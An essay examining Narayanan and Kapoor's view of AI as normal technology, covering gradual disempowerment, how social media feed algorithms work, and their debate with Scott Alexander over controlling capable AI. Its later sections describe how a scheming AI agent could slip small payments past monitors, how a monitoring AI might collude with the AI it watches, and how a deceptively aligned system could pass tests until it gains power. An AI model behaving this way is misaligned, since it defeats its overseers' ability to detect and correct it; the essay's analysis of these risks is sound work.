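# Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's skepticism about algorithmic loss of control

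## What losing control to algorithms could mean, and what the authors deny

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are computer scientists who describe artificial intelligence as a "normal technology". They mean that AI is a tool, comparable to electricity or the internet, that people can and should keep under control. In their view, its harms come mostly from what people and institutions do with it. They disagree with researchers who fear that humanity will lose control of AI, either because a machine seizes power or because people give up control little by little. Evidence in this dispute often comes from recommendation algorithms, the software that selects and ranks what each social media user sees.

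Narayanan is a professor of computer science at Princeton University, where he has directed the Center for Information Technology Policy. Kapoor used to work on AI at Facebook and was a PhD candidate at Princeton when the journalist Derek Thompson wrote about the pair in May 2026. Their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024) is about AI's present and near-term effects. Watters (2026) calls it a bestseller in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk critical of their work.

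Two essays for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University contain much of the argument. Narayanan wrote *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) alone, and he and Kapoor wrote *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which they say states a worldview rather than defending it point by point. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they corrected misreadings and announced a book on the same framework for 2027. Their longest later piece on safety, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), followed a summer in which AI agents being tested at OpenAI hacked another company.

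### Sudden and slow loss of control

People have lost control of AI when they can no longer direct or correct what AI systems do or cause. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, traces the best-known version, a sudden loss of control, to two theses that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made prominent. The first is that a system of any level of intelligence could have any final goal. The second is that very different goals call for the same intermediate steps, such as gathering resources and avoiding shutdown. Together, they imply that a system whose only goal is to make paperclips has a reason to stop people from switching it off, and perhaps to use up what they need to live.

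People could also lose control slowly, without such a machine. Jan Kulveit and colleagues named this "gradual disempowerment" in January 2025 and, as *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) recounts, contrasted it with a sudden loss of control. In this scenario, people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them there, without a takeover at any point.

The argument begins with the claim that institutions serve people as well as they do partly because of laws and elections, and partly because they need people to function. The second reason doesn't depend on anyone's goodwill. A firm needs workers and customers with wages to spend. A government that is funded by income tax and recruits its army from the population has to keep that population fairly healthy, educated and willing. Ideas and stories spread only if people find them worth passing on.

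AI could remove institutions' need for people's cooperation. If software does the work of clerks, soldiers, writers and officials at lower cost, an employer or a state can manage without those people, and their threat to stop cooperating carries little weight. Competition gives companies and governments a reason to replace people even if all of them would prefer that everybody stopped. A company that keeps people in jobs that AI does better falls behind one that replaces them, and a government that holds back risks a weaker economy and army. Where an institution already rewards something that people do not want, AI systems may also pursue that reward harder than human staff would.

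The losses then reinforce one another. Economic power shapes politics and culture, so owners who no longer need workers can press for laws that free them from supporting those workers, and a public that gets its ideas from AI systems may not object. The change may become irreversible because people would reverse it through strikes, boycotts and refusals to serve, which have lost their force. All of this could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner intended.

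*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, non-linear and caused by many agents. It traces one route, in which capable AI comes into wide use, people lose their jobs, and without income they cannot afford basic needs. Because no single system causes this harm, much of the remedy has to come downstream, in how a society absorbs AI and provides for its members. Narayanan and Kapoor also want the main defenses to be downstream of the AI model, so they are closer to those who warn of gradual loss of control on remedies than on forecasts.

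*Why do we need social singularity?* objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technical progress alongside the decline in human influence. If AI stalls before it can replace most officials and soldiers, institutions will still need them. The argument also overstates how much institutions serve people because they need them. Many states support pensioners, whose labor nobody needs. A defender can reply that pensioners vote and that workers expect to grow old, so the support still depends on people with leverage. That reply is reasonable, but it implies that votes can protect people who have no economic value to anyone. The question is then whether votes would keep their force once most voters were in that position.

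### Why social media feeds look like an early case

Some writers think part of this has already happened. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that an algorithm rewarded for clicks can raise its score by changing users so that their clicks become easier to predict. The historian Yuval Noah Harari and the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin wrote in *The New York Times* in March 2023 that social media was humanity's first contact with AI, and that humanity had lost. Kasirzadeh counts recommender systems among the sources of AI's present social risks, and imagines a scenario for 2040 in which AI assistants built into these systems steadily push on each user's opinions and adapt to the response.

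Social media resembles gradual disempowerment in that companies were under competitive pressure and the corrections were weak. Narayanan and Kapoor grant much of this. In *AI as Normal Technology* they write that TikTok put pressure on its rivals to make their feeds rely more on recommendation, that market forces arguably failed to align revenue with social benefit, and that regulators were slow. They contrast this with transport, where investigators can usually trace the harm from a vehicle failure to the product, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still disagree about which harms social media causes. Car safety standards also had more than a century to develop, and in the early decades few people held manufacturers responsible for safety. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some future uses of AI to be more like transport and others more like social media.

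However, the argument about a slow loss of control depends partly on institutions no longer needing the public, and feeds cannot show what happens then. A platform that sells attention needs people as much as any factory ever did, and critics say it serves them badly anyway. If the critics are right, feeds show that being needed never gave people much assurance of being served well.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor deny

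Narayanan and Kapoor reject technological determinism, especially the idea of AI as an agent that determines its own future. They argue that people's decisions about where to install AI, what to let it do and who answers for the damage shape a society's course more than anything in the technology does. They accept that software can act without supervision or do things its developers never wanted, and their September 2026 essay is about agents that did. They also hold that capable systems need not acquire power, which is their main answer to the sudden scenario.

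Narayanan and Kapoor take slow harms very seriously, including entrenched discrimination, mass job losses in particular occupations, rising inequality, concentrated power, the decline of the free press, democratic backsliding and mass surveillance. If AI is a normal technology, they write, these harms become far more important than the catastrophic risks. They attribute them to people and organizations that use AI to advance their own interests, with AI amplifying existing instabilities. Their use of "normal" allows for serious problems. In Thompson's summary of their view, it is normal for a new technology to produce monopolies that governments have to rein in, and to go through years of safety chaos before regulation catches up, as American meatpacking and coal mining did.

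Narayanan and Kapoor explain their position using Kasirzadeh's distinction between "decisive" and "accumulative" existential risks. A decisive risk is an abrupt, large-scale event that would end humanity or ruin its prospects beyond recovery. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions that weaken a society's resilience until some trigger causes a collapse it cannot recover from. (Gradual disempowerment is similar, but it could end without any collapse, in a rich and orderly world that people no longer control.) Narayanan and Kapoor say the shift of attention they recommend is roughly from decisive toward accumulative risks, with two differences. Kasirzadeh's account relies largely on threat actors such as cyberattackers, while they worry about "the current path of capitalism". They also think such risks are extremely serious but unlikely to be existential.

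The remark about threat actors is only half fair. Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario does include criminals who turn household devices into networks for attacking power grids, and small laboratories that use AI to design pathogens. But other parts of it need no attacker and sound a lot like the current path of capitalism. Governments spread surveillance until people censor themselves, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.

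The second difference matters more. Narayanan and Kapoor give little direct argument for it, but their wider case offers some support. The 2025 guide describes a long causal chain between a gain in AI's capability and its effect on society, with many points at which individuals, firms and governments can intervene. They also expect that as machines take over tasks, more and more human work will consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a November 2025 essay written with forecasters who expect AI to transform the world within a decade, they accept that AI could automate most cognitive tasks in the long run. But they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. If they are right about that, institutions will still need people, so the slow argument fails at its first step.

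In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, the author understood Narayanan to expect AI to take over most of the decision-making of someone like Tim Cook, the longtime head of Apple, and asked what would then be left for human brains to do, while worrying about having misunderstood him. People could still supervise the AI, but they would barely be needed if they mostly approved what it had decided. Narayanan and Kapoor recognize this problem, and write that a rule requiring human approval for every AI decision tends to turn the human into a rubber stamp or else make the system lose out to a less safe competitor. They prefer audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs, and they predict that market forces will mostly keep people in charge, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. But market forces will favor human control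 only while it saves more by reducing errors than it costs, and will favor loosening it after that.

A second weakness is that Narayanan and Kapoor mix forecast with advice. They describe "AI is normal technology" as a description of the present, a prediction and a prescription. In the joint essay, they agree that current AI systems must not have autonomous control over critical systems, including government decision-making. That is sound advice, but the theory of gradual disempowerment predicts that competing governments and firms will be tempted to ignore it.

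The historical evidence is also inconclusive. Narayanan and Kapoor point to the Industrial Revolution, whose harsh conditions and inequality provoked socialism and Marxism. Societies recovered from much of that misery partly because factories stopped when workers walked out. According to the slow argument, AI is likely to remove this kind of leverage.

### Control over design and control over effects

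"Control" can mean two things in these debates. Control over design is the ability to set a system's objective, inputs and limits, or to switch it off. Control over effects is the ability to achieve desired social results by changing the design. The two can differ greatly, as they do in a road network.

In Braess's paradox, adding a road makes every driver's trip longer. Suppose 4,000 drivers cross a city every morning by a northern or a southern route. Each route has a wide stretch that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow stretch that takes one minute for every hundred cars on it. The narrow stretch comes first in the north and last in the south. Drivers split evenly between the routes, so each trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. Planners then build a very fast link from the end of the northern narrow stretch to the start of the southern one. Any single driver now saves time by using both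 narrow stretches and skipping the wide ones. So all 4,000 do this, each narrow stretch takes 40 minutes, and the trip takes 80. Nobody switches back, because an old route would take 85 minutes.

The planners had complete control over the design. They wanted shorter trips and got longer ones because the delay is an emergent effect of many drivers reacting to one another, which nobody could see by studying any one driver or road. Narayanan and Kapoor say that cars, social media and AI also have emergent effects. They give the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the AI 2027 scenario, who in 2021 predicted what 2026 would look like. They write that he was eerily accurate about the technology, but that his predictions about its social effects did not even point in the right direction overall, as he conceded. They conclude that governments should rely less on foresight and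 more on resilience, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it. They also admit that the original essay should have made clearer that this applies to diffuse harms as well as catastrophes.

Resilience requires that someone can still correct the problem. City planners who measure travel times can close the link and return the trip to 65 minutes. They had poor control over effects for a while, but they never lost control. Suppose instead that a company owns the link and collects a small toll from every car. The company could close the link but has no reason to, and no driver can make it do so, even though all the drivers would gain. The harm now comes from an institution's choice, as Narayanan and Kapoor would say, but the drivers have still lost control of it unless a government steps in. A government that depends on the drivers' taxes and votes probably will, but one that depends on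 the tolls may not.

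## How recommendation algorithms work and who controls their effects

In a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan writes that a social media company has almost complete control over what it recommends to each user, whereas a search engine has to stick to what the user typed. He also says that engineers have "very little" control over the effects of recommendation algorithms. Both can be true because companies control the design, including what people see, but the effects also depend on how millions of people respond.

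### How software builds a feed

The software first narrows an enormous number of posts to a few hundred candidates. This step has to be fast but doesn't have to be accurate, because the software ranks the candidates later.

For each candidate, the software then estimates how likely the user is to engage with it. Engagement is a score based only on moment-to-moment actions, such as likes, comments and seconds watched. Companies also care about advertising revenue and whether people will still use the app next year, but they can't measure how a single post affects either. They can see almost immediately whether the user liked the post or swiped past it.

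The estimate is based on how similar users engaged with similar posts. Two users count as similar mainly if they have engaged with the same things. Whom they follow can also help, and age, language and location matter mostly for new users. Posts count as similar if they share a topic or, once they have been up for a while, if the same people engaged with them. Past behavior matters most because there is so much data on it. Narayanan estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of over half a million videos. Such records can reveal things that a company never asked about. Netflix doesn't ask for users' race, but some Black users complained that it advertised films to them with pictures of minor Black characters.

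The software then sorts the candidates by predicted engagement and adjusts the results. It spreads out posts by the same person, includes a few posts on unfamiliar topics to test whether the user likes them, and may lower posts that another program has flagged as probable hate speech. X, formerly Twitter, still built its feed in much this way when it published its code in August 2026. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an analysis of that code, the software predicts about sixty different actions for each post. It then multiplies the score of an author's second post by 0.625 and the score of any post from an account the user doesn't follow by 0.75.

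The algorithms predict individual users' behavior poorly. On most platforms, users engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts, and even on TikTok the figure is only a little over 5%. Narayanan says this is because people are hard to predict. The algorithms do much better in aggregate, both at finding posts that will appeal to many people and at finding the few people who will enjoy an obscure post. He thinks this aggregate performance is the source of their power and their dangers. The low engagement rates are some evidence against Russell's idea that these algorithms mold users into more predictable clickers, since users are still this hard to predict after years of optimization.

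### One number in Facebook's formula

In 2018 Facebook began to score posts by "meaningful social interactions". Its stated goal was to show people more from friends and family and less from media and brands. Narayanan pieced the formula together from the company's statements and from documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked. Machine learning estimates the probability that a user will like a post, reshare it, comment on it and so on. Facebook's staff set a weight for each type of interaction by hand. The software multiplies each probability by its weight, adds up the results, and adjusts the total for how close the user is to the poster:

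score = closeness × (chance of a like × weight of a like + chance of a reshare × weight of a reshare + …)

A simplified example with invented probabilities shows how much the weights matter. It compares two posts by equally close friends and counts only likes and reshares. Post A, perhaps a holiday photo, has a 0.20 chance of a like and a 0.001 chance of a reshare. Post B, perhaps an angry remark about politics, has a 0.05 chance of a like and a 0.02 chance of a reshare. Facebook at first weighted a reshare 30 times as heavily as a like. If a like counts as 1, post A scores 0.20 + 0.001 × 30 = 0.23 and post B scores 0.05 + 0.02 × 30 = 0.65, so the angry remark ranks higher.

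In 2019 Facebook realized that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and in 2020 it cut the reshare weight to 1.5. This change alone moves the holiday photo, post A, above post B, with a score of about 0.20 against 0.08.

Narayanan thinks the 2020 change may have backfired, as the 2018 change had, so the company may have less control than the example suggests. The weight for comments stayed high, and posting something divisive is a reliable way to get comments. Fox News had long done this, and a former social media producer described it as deliberate. Narayanan admits that nobody outside the company can be sure what the change did without more internal documents. The example leaves out the possibility of a backfire because it holds the two posts fixed, whereas real publishers change what they post when the weights change.

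### Why engineers have "very little" control

A feed's effects are emergent, like the longer trips that can result from adding a road in Braess's paradox, because users and publishers react to the feed and the software then learns from their reactions. Twitter published its ranking formula in 2023, along with code that multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, Narayanan warned against concluding that those posts reached two to four times as many people. The increase could be smaller or larger, depending on the user and the post, and only Twitter could know its size, if it had run the tests.

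Narayanan also simulated demotion, in which a platform makes a post less visible without removing it. In his model, people who see a post sometimes reshare it, and without demotion it reaches most of the network. Cutting each user's chance of seeing the post by 10% makes almost no difference, but cutting it by 20% reduces the post's reach tenfold. As in an epidemic, a post keeps spreading only if every ten people who see it pass it on to more than ten others. If they would normally pass it on to 12, a 10% cut lowers that to 10.8 and the post still spreads, but a 20% cut lowers it to 9.6 and the post dies out. An engineer who doesn't know how close a post is to this threshold can't tell whether a small demotion will do nothing or eliminate most of its reach.

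Engineers also have few settings to work with. In 2010, Facebook's staff still decided by hand how much to favor photos over text. Machine learning took over that decision, and the 2018 formula left them with the interaction weights and the adjustment for closeness. X's code has about sixty weights, but they all apply to user actions, such as replying or copying a link, so there is no weight for spreading more accurate health advice.

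Narayanan traces much of this lack of control to two principles that he infers from Facebook's design and its engineers' leaked discussions. One is neutrality, meaning that Facebook demotes a growing list of things that break its rules or come close, but has no view about what kinds of content should do well. In practice, this rewards people who are best at attracting engagement and people who already have a large audience. On Twitter, for example, the top 1% of authors got 80% of all views.

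The other principle is that "the algorithm knows best". Narayanan imagines someone at Facebook proposing to show more posts about work during office hours. An engineer might answer that people may prefer a distraction at work, and that if they don't, the software will detect that without help. This attitude persists. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that X announced in January 2026 that it had removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" from its system.

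Companies' financial interests also shape the effects of recommendation algorithms. In early 2021, Facebook asked users which posts were good or bad for the world and trained a model to demote the bad ones. The model did what the engineers wanted, but people opened the app less often, so the company chose to use a weaker version.

Facebook could see the downside of its model because it ran an A/B test, which gives a change to a randomly chosen group of users and compares them with everyone else. Such tests are good at detecting quick effects, such as people opening the app less that week, but worse at detecting slow ones, because few companies will wait a year for an answer. When Facebook did wait, it found that sending more notifications raised engagement at first and lowered it over the year.

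These tests can't detect harm to a whole society. If a new ranking helps put a town's newspaper out of business, users in both groups lose the newspaper, so comparing them shows no difference. Narayanan calls measuring this kind of effect "impossible even in theory". That goes slightly too far, since a company could change the feed in some towns and not in others, and then count newspapers. But comparing towns wouldn't reveal damage to national politics, which would affect all of them.

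So engineers have little control partly because crowds are hard to predict, which no company can help. They also have little control because companies choose not to say what they want feeds to promote, and choose to judge every change by numbers that leave out the worst harms.

### What happened when researchers changed the ranking

Narayanan is against solving the problem by going back to chronological feeds, which show the newest posts first. By 2016 Instagram's users were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds, so Instagram needed some way to choose which posts to show them. Chronological feeds also give an advantage to people who are already popular. He objects to ranking by engagement, but thinks other kinds of ranking could counteract harmful patterns.

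A large experiment gives another reason to doubt that switching the algorithm off would undo its effects. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to use it for about seven weeks in 2023. In all, 4,965 people finished the study. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one made users 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. It had no measurable effect on which party they supported or on their hostility to the other one.

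Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect in the opposite direction. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and that they kept following them after it was switched off. Closing the new link in the road example gives drivers their old trip back, but switching off X's algorithm did not restore people's old opinions, at least within seven weeks. Some of the difference between the effects of the two switches may come from differences between the people, since 76% had been on the algorithmic feed, which is the default, and the rest had presumably chosen to leave it.

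Changing what the algorithm favors had clearer results. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) built a browser extension that re-ranked the X feeds of 1,256 Americans during the 2024 election campaign. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility toward the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged those expressing at least four. After three days of normal use, the extension moved flagged posts down in some people's feeds and added them to others' for a week, while control groups kept their usual feeds.

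People who saw fewer flagged posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer toward the other party than their control group, on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. Both changes are small, and the first is barely statistically significant, but Piccardi and colleagues calculate that each equals at least three years of growth in hostility between American parties. They found no significant change in how long people spent on X or how often people liked or reshared posts.

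The researchers had more than "very little" control over effects. They changed the ranking to produce a particular social result and got it within a week. To do this, they gave up neutrality and decided in advance which political posts should do badly, which Narayanan says Facebook's engineers avoid doing. The result therefore supports his view that the companies' principles are a large part of the problem. But so few users were involved that politicians and publishers had no reason to respond. If X made the same change for everyone, some of them would probably learn to write hostile posts that the model doesn't flag, and nobody knows how much of the benefit would remain.

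### Why feeds went worse than cars

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor say social media has gone worse than self-driving cars or aviation. They argue that companies neglecting safety to compete is an old problem with a known solution. Steamboat companies and meatpackers cut corners because the harm fell on other people, and stopped when regulation made the companies answer for it.

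Carelessness hurt self-driving car companies from early on. Waymo was cautious and leads the industry. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its license and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that differences in safety helped cause these outcomes. Regulators played a small part, mostly by gathering evidence, setting standards and having the power to revoke licenses.

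None of this worked well for feeds, probably in large part because it is hard to trace harm to a particular product. If nobody can show which design made a country's politics angrier, regulators can't penalize the company for it and customers can't punish it by leaving. The companies' own A/B tests don't show this either. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to collect evidence and require transparency early, while a new use of AI is still spreading, and the history of feeds is a good argument for that.

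### Who can make a company change its feed

People who warn of gradual disempowerment could cite this history for much of their argument. Facebook's attempt to get more posts from friends produced more outrage, which nobody there had chosen. Competition limited the options, and Narayanan himself says a mainstream platform can't realistically offer only a chronological feed. He also argues that feeds weaken institutions such as journalism and science by rewarding what is engaging over what editors and peer reviewers would judge accurate.

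Users don't seem to be getting what they want either. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which researchers asked 715 X users about their values and then examined their feeds. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them, apparently because people often engage with what angers them.

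Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that people set the algorithms' objectives and have often changed them. YouTube ranked videos by clicks until 2012, when it switched to watch time because ranking by clicks had filled the site with misleading and sexualized thumbnails. Instagram reversed some changes in 2022 after users protested. X adjusts its weights every few weeks, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by the commentator Mick that tracks the published code. Edelson (2025) also finds, in *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them*, that what a feed shows depends heavily on its designers' goals. She adds that, as with cars, the safest choice is sometimes not the most profitable.

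Governments can also force changes. X's code includes a filter for Brazil's 2026 elections, which keeps certain posts out of recommendations to comply with electoral law. According to *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026), Meta said for years that making its apps meaningfully safer would break them, but it agreed to new features and settings for teenagers when it faced the attorneys general of almost every US state.

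This record supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view on control over design. Companies could change their feeds whenever they had a strong enough reason, but that reason was usually that the product had become worse, users were complaining or a government was insisting. Companies have much less reason to act on a harm that annoys nobody, and users may not notice it. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, 74% of participants said the extension had made no difference to their experience of X.

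People can't protest against a change they haven't noticed, so correcting this kind of harm depends on researchers who can detect it and officials who will act on what they find. Researchers ran both experiments on X's feed without the company's help. By the spring of 2023, Twitter had fired its algorithmic transparency team and ended most outside research through its data service. Narayanan placed some hope in the audits that the European Union's Digital Services Act requires.

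## The argument that capable AI can be kept from gaining power

The companies that run social media feeds have always been able to change them, and Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep this kind of control over far more capable AI. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that the important thing about an AI system is its power rather than its intelligence. AI will probably keep getting more capable, but people lose control only if that capability turns into power, which they can prevent. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI won't be much more capable than people who use AI, and they note that engineers know many ways to limit what a system can do. They also expect businesses and regulators to insist on such limits, and think a system will have to perform well on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones.

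Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, disputes most of these steps in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025).

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea, common among people who expect superintelligence, of a scale of intelligence with animals near the bottom, humans higher up and future AI far above. They argue that nobody has defined intelligence well enough to compare species, let alone measured it as a single number. They prefer to consider power, the ability to modify one's environment. People today can change the planet's climate and their distant ancestors couldn't, because knowledge and tools have improved while human bodies and brains have stayed much the same.

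Alexander answers with a tongue-in-cheek 2017 paper that uses this style of argument to prove that no machine can be larger than a human. Size, like intelligence, is hard to define, since a forty-foot snake is longer than a person but much narrower. A jumbo jet is still larger than a person, and an AI could likewise be so far ahead of people that the difficulty of defining intelligence wouldn't matter. Alexander also argues that people needed intelligence to invent their tools.

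This dispute matters less than it seems, because Narayanan and Kapoor can state the fear in their own terms: AI systems may gain power as they become more capable, and enough power may lead to a loss of control. Alexander's side doubts that anyone can keep a very capable system from gaining power, so it wants to make sure the system has good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor consider alignment too brittle to rely on, so they want to keep capable systems from gaining power. They accept that capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, so more capable AI does not by itself refute their position.

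In their September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor write that many of the limits on an AI system's power are, and should be, outside the system. A model that improves its own reasoning still doesn't have a bank's passwords or the authority to sign a contract. It would have to get these from people or steal them. A capable enough system might hack past its restrictions or persuade someone to help, so the argument depends a lot on how much better than people AI could become at deception and hacking.

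### People with AI against AI alone

Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. They make an exception for tasks that depend on speed, such as chess, where a person working with a computer can hardly do better than play the computer's moves. They think few real-world tasks are like this. For those that are, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers can automate the fast part and leave people in charge of the whole.

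Speed doesn't explain every case, though. Predictions of protein structures had stalled at about 40% accuracy before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%, and AI has since proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for years.

The comparison is also flawed because people with AI can always match AI alone by copying it. A chess player who copies every move from an engine will play superbly but have no influence on the game. The premise could therefore stay true long after people had stopped controlling anything. A better test is whether people still add something to what the AI does.

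Narayanan and Kapoor offer two predictions that bear on this. They say AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple software. They say the same about persuading people to act against their own interests. In both tasks, they think, skilled people are already close to the limit that chance imposes. (Nobody can call a fair coin correctly more than half the time, however clever they are.)

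Alexander sees no reason to put the limit at the level of today's best humans. Someone writing in 1980 would have put it at the level of professional pundits. Then the political scientist Philip Tetlock identified "superforecasters" who did better, and later teams and software did better still. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they never meant a fixed number, since better polls and tools, including AI, will raise human performance too. They argue that forecasting, unlike chess, doesn't benefit from enormous amounts of computation, so a trained team with simple tools can achieve nearly all the accuracy possible.

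Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't clearly outperform skilled human forecasters has held so far, but it may not hold for much longer. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, by 2026 language models were better at forecasting than the median member of the public and about 20% behind superforecasters. The institute projected that they would catch up by the middle of 2027. Matching superforecasters wouldn't refute the prediction, but for it to remain true, the models would have to stop improving almost as soon as they caught up, and nothing in the trend suggests they will.

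The evidence on persuasion is harder to use. In a controlled experiment published in 2025, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents in most one-on-one debates when it could tailor its arguments to the other person. But people lose nothing by agreeing with a debater. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made this complaint about *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, a study in which some tests asked participants to give up nothing and others asked for little, such as giving a £20 bonus to charity. People have also linked several suicides to chatbots, including those of a fourteen-year-old and a Belgian man. These cases suggest that a chatbot can contribute to terrible harm, but they don't show how it compares with a skilled human manipulator. That comparison may also be the wrong one for safety, since a chatbot only as persuasive as an ordinary swindler could still talk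 to millions of people at once.

### Control without alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor see a limited role both for trusting a model's alignment and for having a person approve everything the model does. They list many methods between these two, most of them from older branches of engineering.

Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its suppliers. Under the principle of least privilege, the agent gets only the access it needs for this task. It can read invoices and pay anyone on an approved list, but it can't add names to the list or open staff records. Monitoring software compares each payment with earlier ones and alerts a person if one looks odd. A circuit breaker stops all payments if the day's total passes a set amount, much as stock exchanges halt trading in a crash. Payments wait a day before they leave the account, so staff can cancel them. Auditors test the agent before it starts work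 and check a sample of its payments every few months. Nobody has to approve each payment or know the agent's actual goals.

AI can also help with control. Narayanan and Kapoor mention models that judge whether a proposed action is safe, systems that pass uncertain cases to a person, and simple, reliable AI that oversees more capable AI. In the 2025 guide they say that controlling AI without aligning it doesn't seem particularly hard and needs no scientific breakthroughs.

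An agent that made random mistakes would soon trip one of these safeguards, but one that was trying to steal might make small, ordinary-looking payments to an approved supplier it was working with. Alexander therefore thinks control is valuable mainly early on, while AI is close to human level, because it gives people time to find something better. He compares Narayanan and Kapoor's methods to ordinary computer security, which works because most attackers have limited resources and your own spam filter isn't working against you. An intelligence agency can't assume either. However good its computer security is, the CIA has to worry that its employees might be Russian spies. If the AI that watches the payments has the same bad aims as the AI that makes them, the two might cooperate.

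The spy comparison is a good one, but it also supports the other side. Intelligence agencies vet their staff but still restrict what each of them can see, because vetting sometimes fails. This is an argument for using both alignment and control. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that Alexander has assumed an opponent far more capable than people with AI, which they deny. So their confidence in control depends heavily on their doubtful claim about human ability. By September 2026, they were also writing that control of AI agents "is not a solved problem", though they still expected extra money to do more good if spent on control than on alignment.

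### Who will insist on control

Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to favor good controls. Where that isn't enough, they want regulators to step in, something regulators were slow to do with social media. They point out that organizations making important decisions about people still mostly use simple, decades-old statistical models. Complex models can fail in ways that testing misses. A tool for predicting sepsis from the health software company Epic did well in the company's own tests, then missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

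Alexander thinks this describes the most careful users, while the least careful ones will determine how quickly AI is adopted. He cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in the guide that such figures mix serious uses with trivial ones. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but many used it for tasks like transcribing notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

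They also distinguish between deployment, when a company makes a product available, and diffusion, when people change how they work to use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users were using them on any given day.

However, access can matter more for control than hours of use. Someone who connects an agent to their email gives it access on the first day. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves worry about a company so large that its failure would be catastrophic. Their example is an agent that controls almost every consumer device and destroys people's data.

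The essay leaves out military AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor say needs its own analysis. Alexander objects that any account of arms races must include the military, and that the US military depends on the same companies as everyone else. In 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. A government that fears falling behind may not want to slow those companies down.

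Kapoor and Narayanan have since conceded that they were too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions. This weakens the argument that market forces would lead companies to take them.

### The paperclip machine

Narayanan and Kapoor think an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would never get the chance to use up what people need to live. They imagine a robot whose owner tells it to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If the robot took the instruction literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its makers would shut it down and redesign it. Organizations give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work, so a machine with no common sense would fail long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

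Alexander's counterexample is Grok, the chatbot built into X. In July 2025 its makers instructed it to avoid political correctness, apparently without checking how literally it would follow the instruction, and it called itself "MechaHitler". The company took it down briefly and then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it for facts. So a system can fail an early test badly and still be used in a role that matters, though Grok's role was less consequential than running a factory.

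Deceptive alignment is a more serious problem for the argument. A system that understood its situation and wanted something its owners didn't want would obey traffic laws and pay for the paperclips until it had enough power to misbehave, because misbehaving earlier would get it shut down. Suppose a company tries out 100 systems, of which 90 are sound, nine are openly faulty and one is deceptive. Its tests remove the nine faulty systems, but the deceptive one remains, with a record as good as those of the 90 sound ones. If it passes more tests of the same kind, the company will trust it more, though it will be no safer.

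Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception. They call it "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, and note that developers test for it. Developers can use AI to detect deception, and they can look inside the system, which an ordinary victim of deception can't do. If developers miss it, the safeguards outside the system, such as spending limits and secure networks, are still in place.

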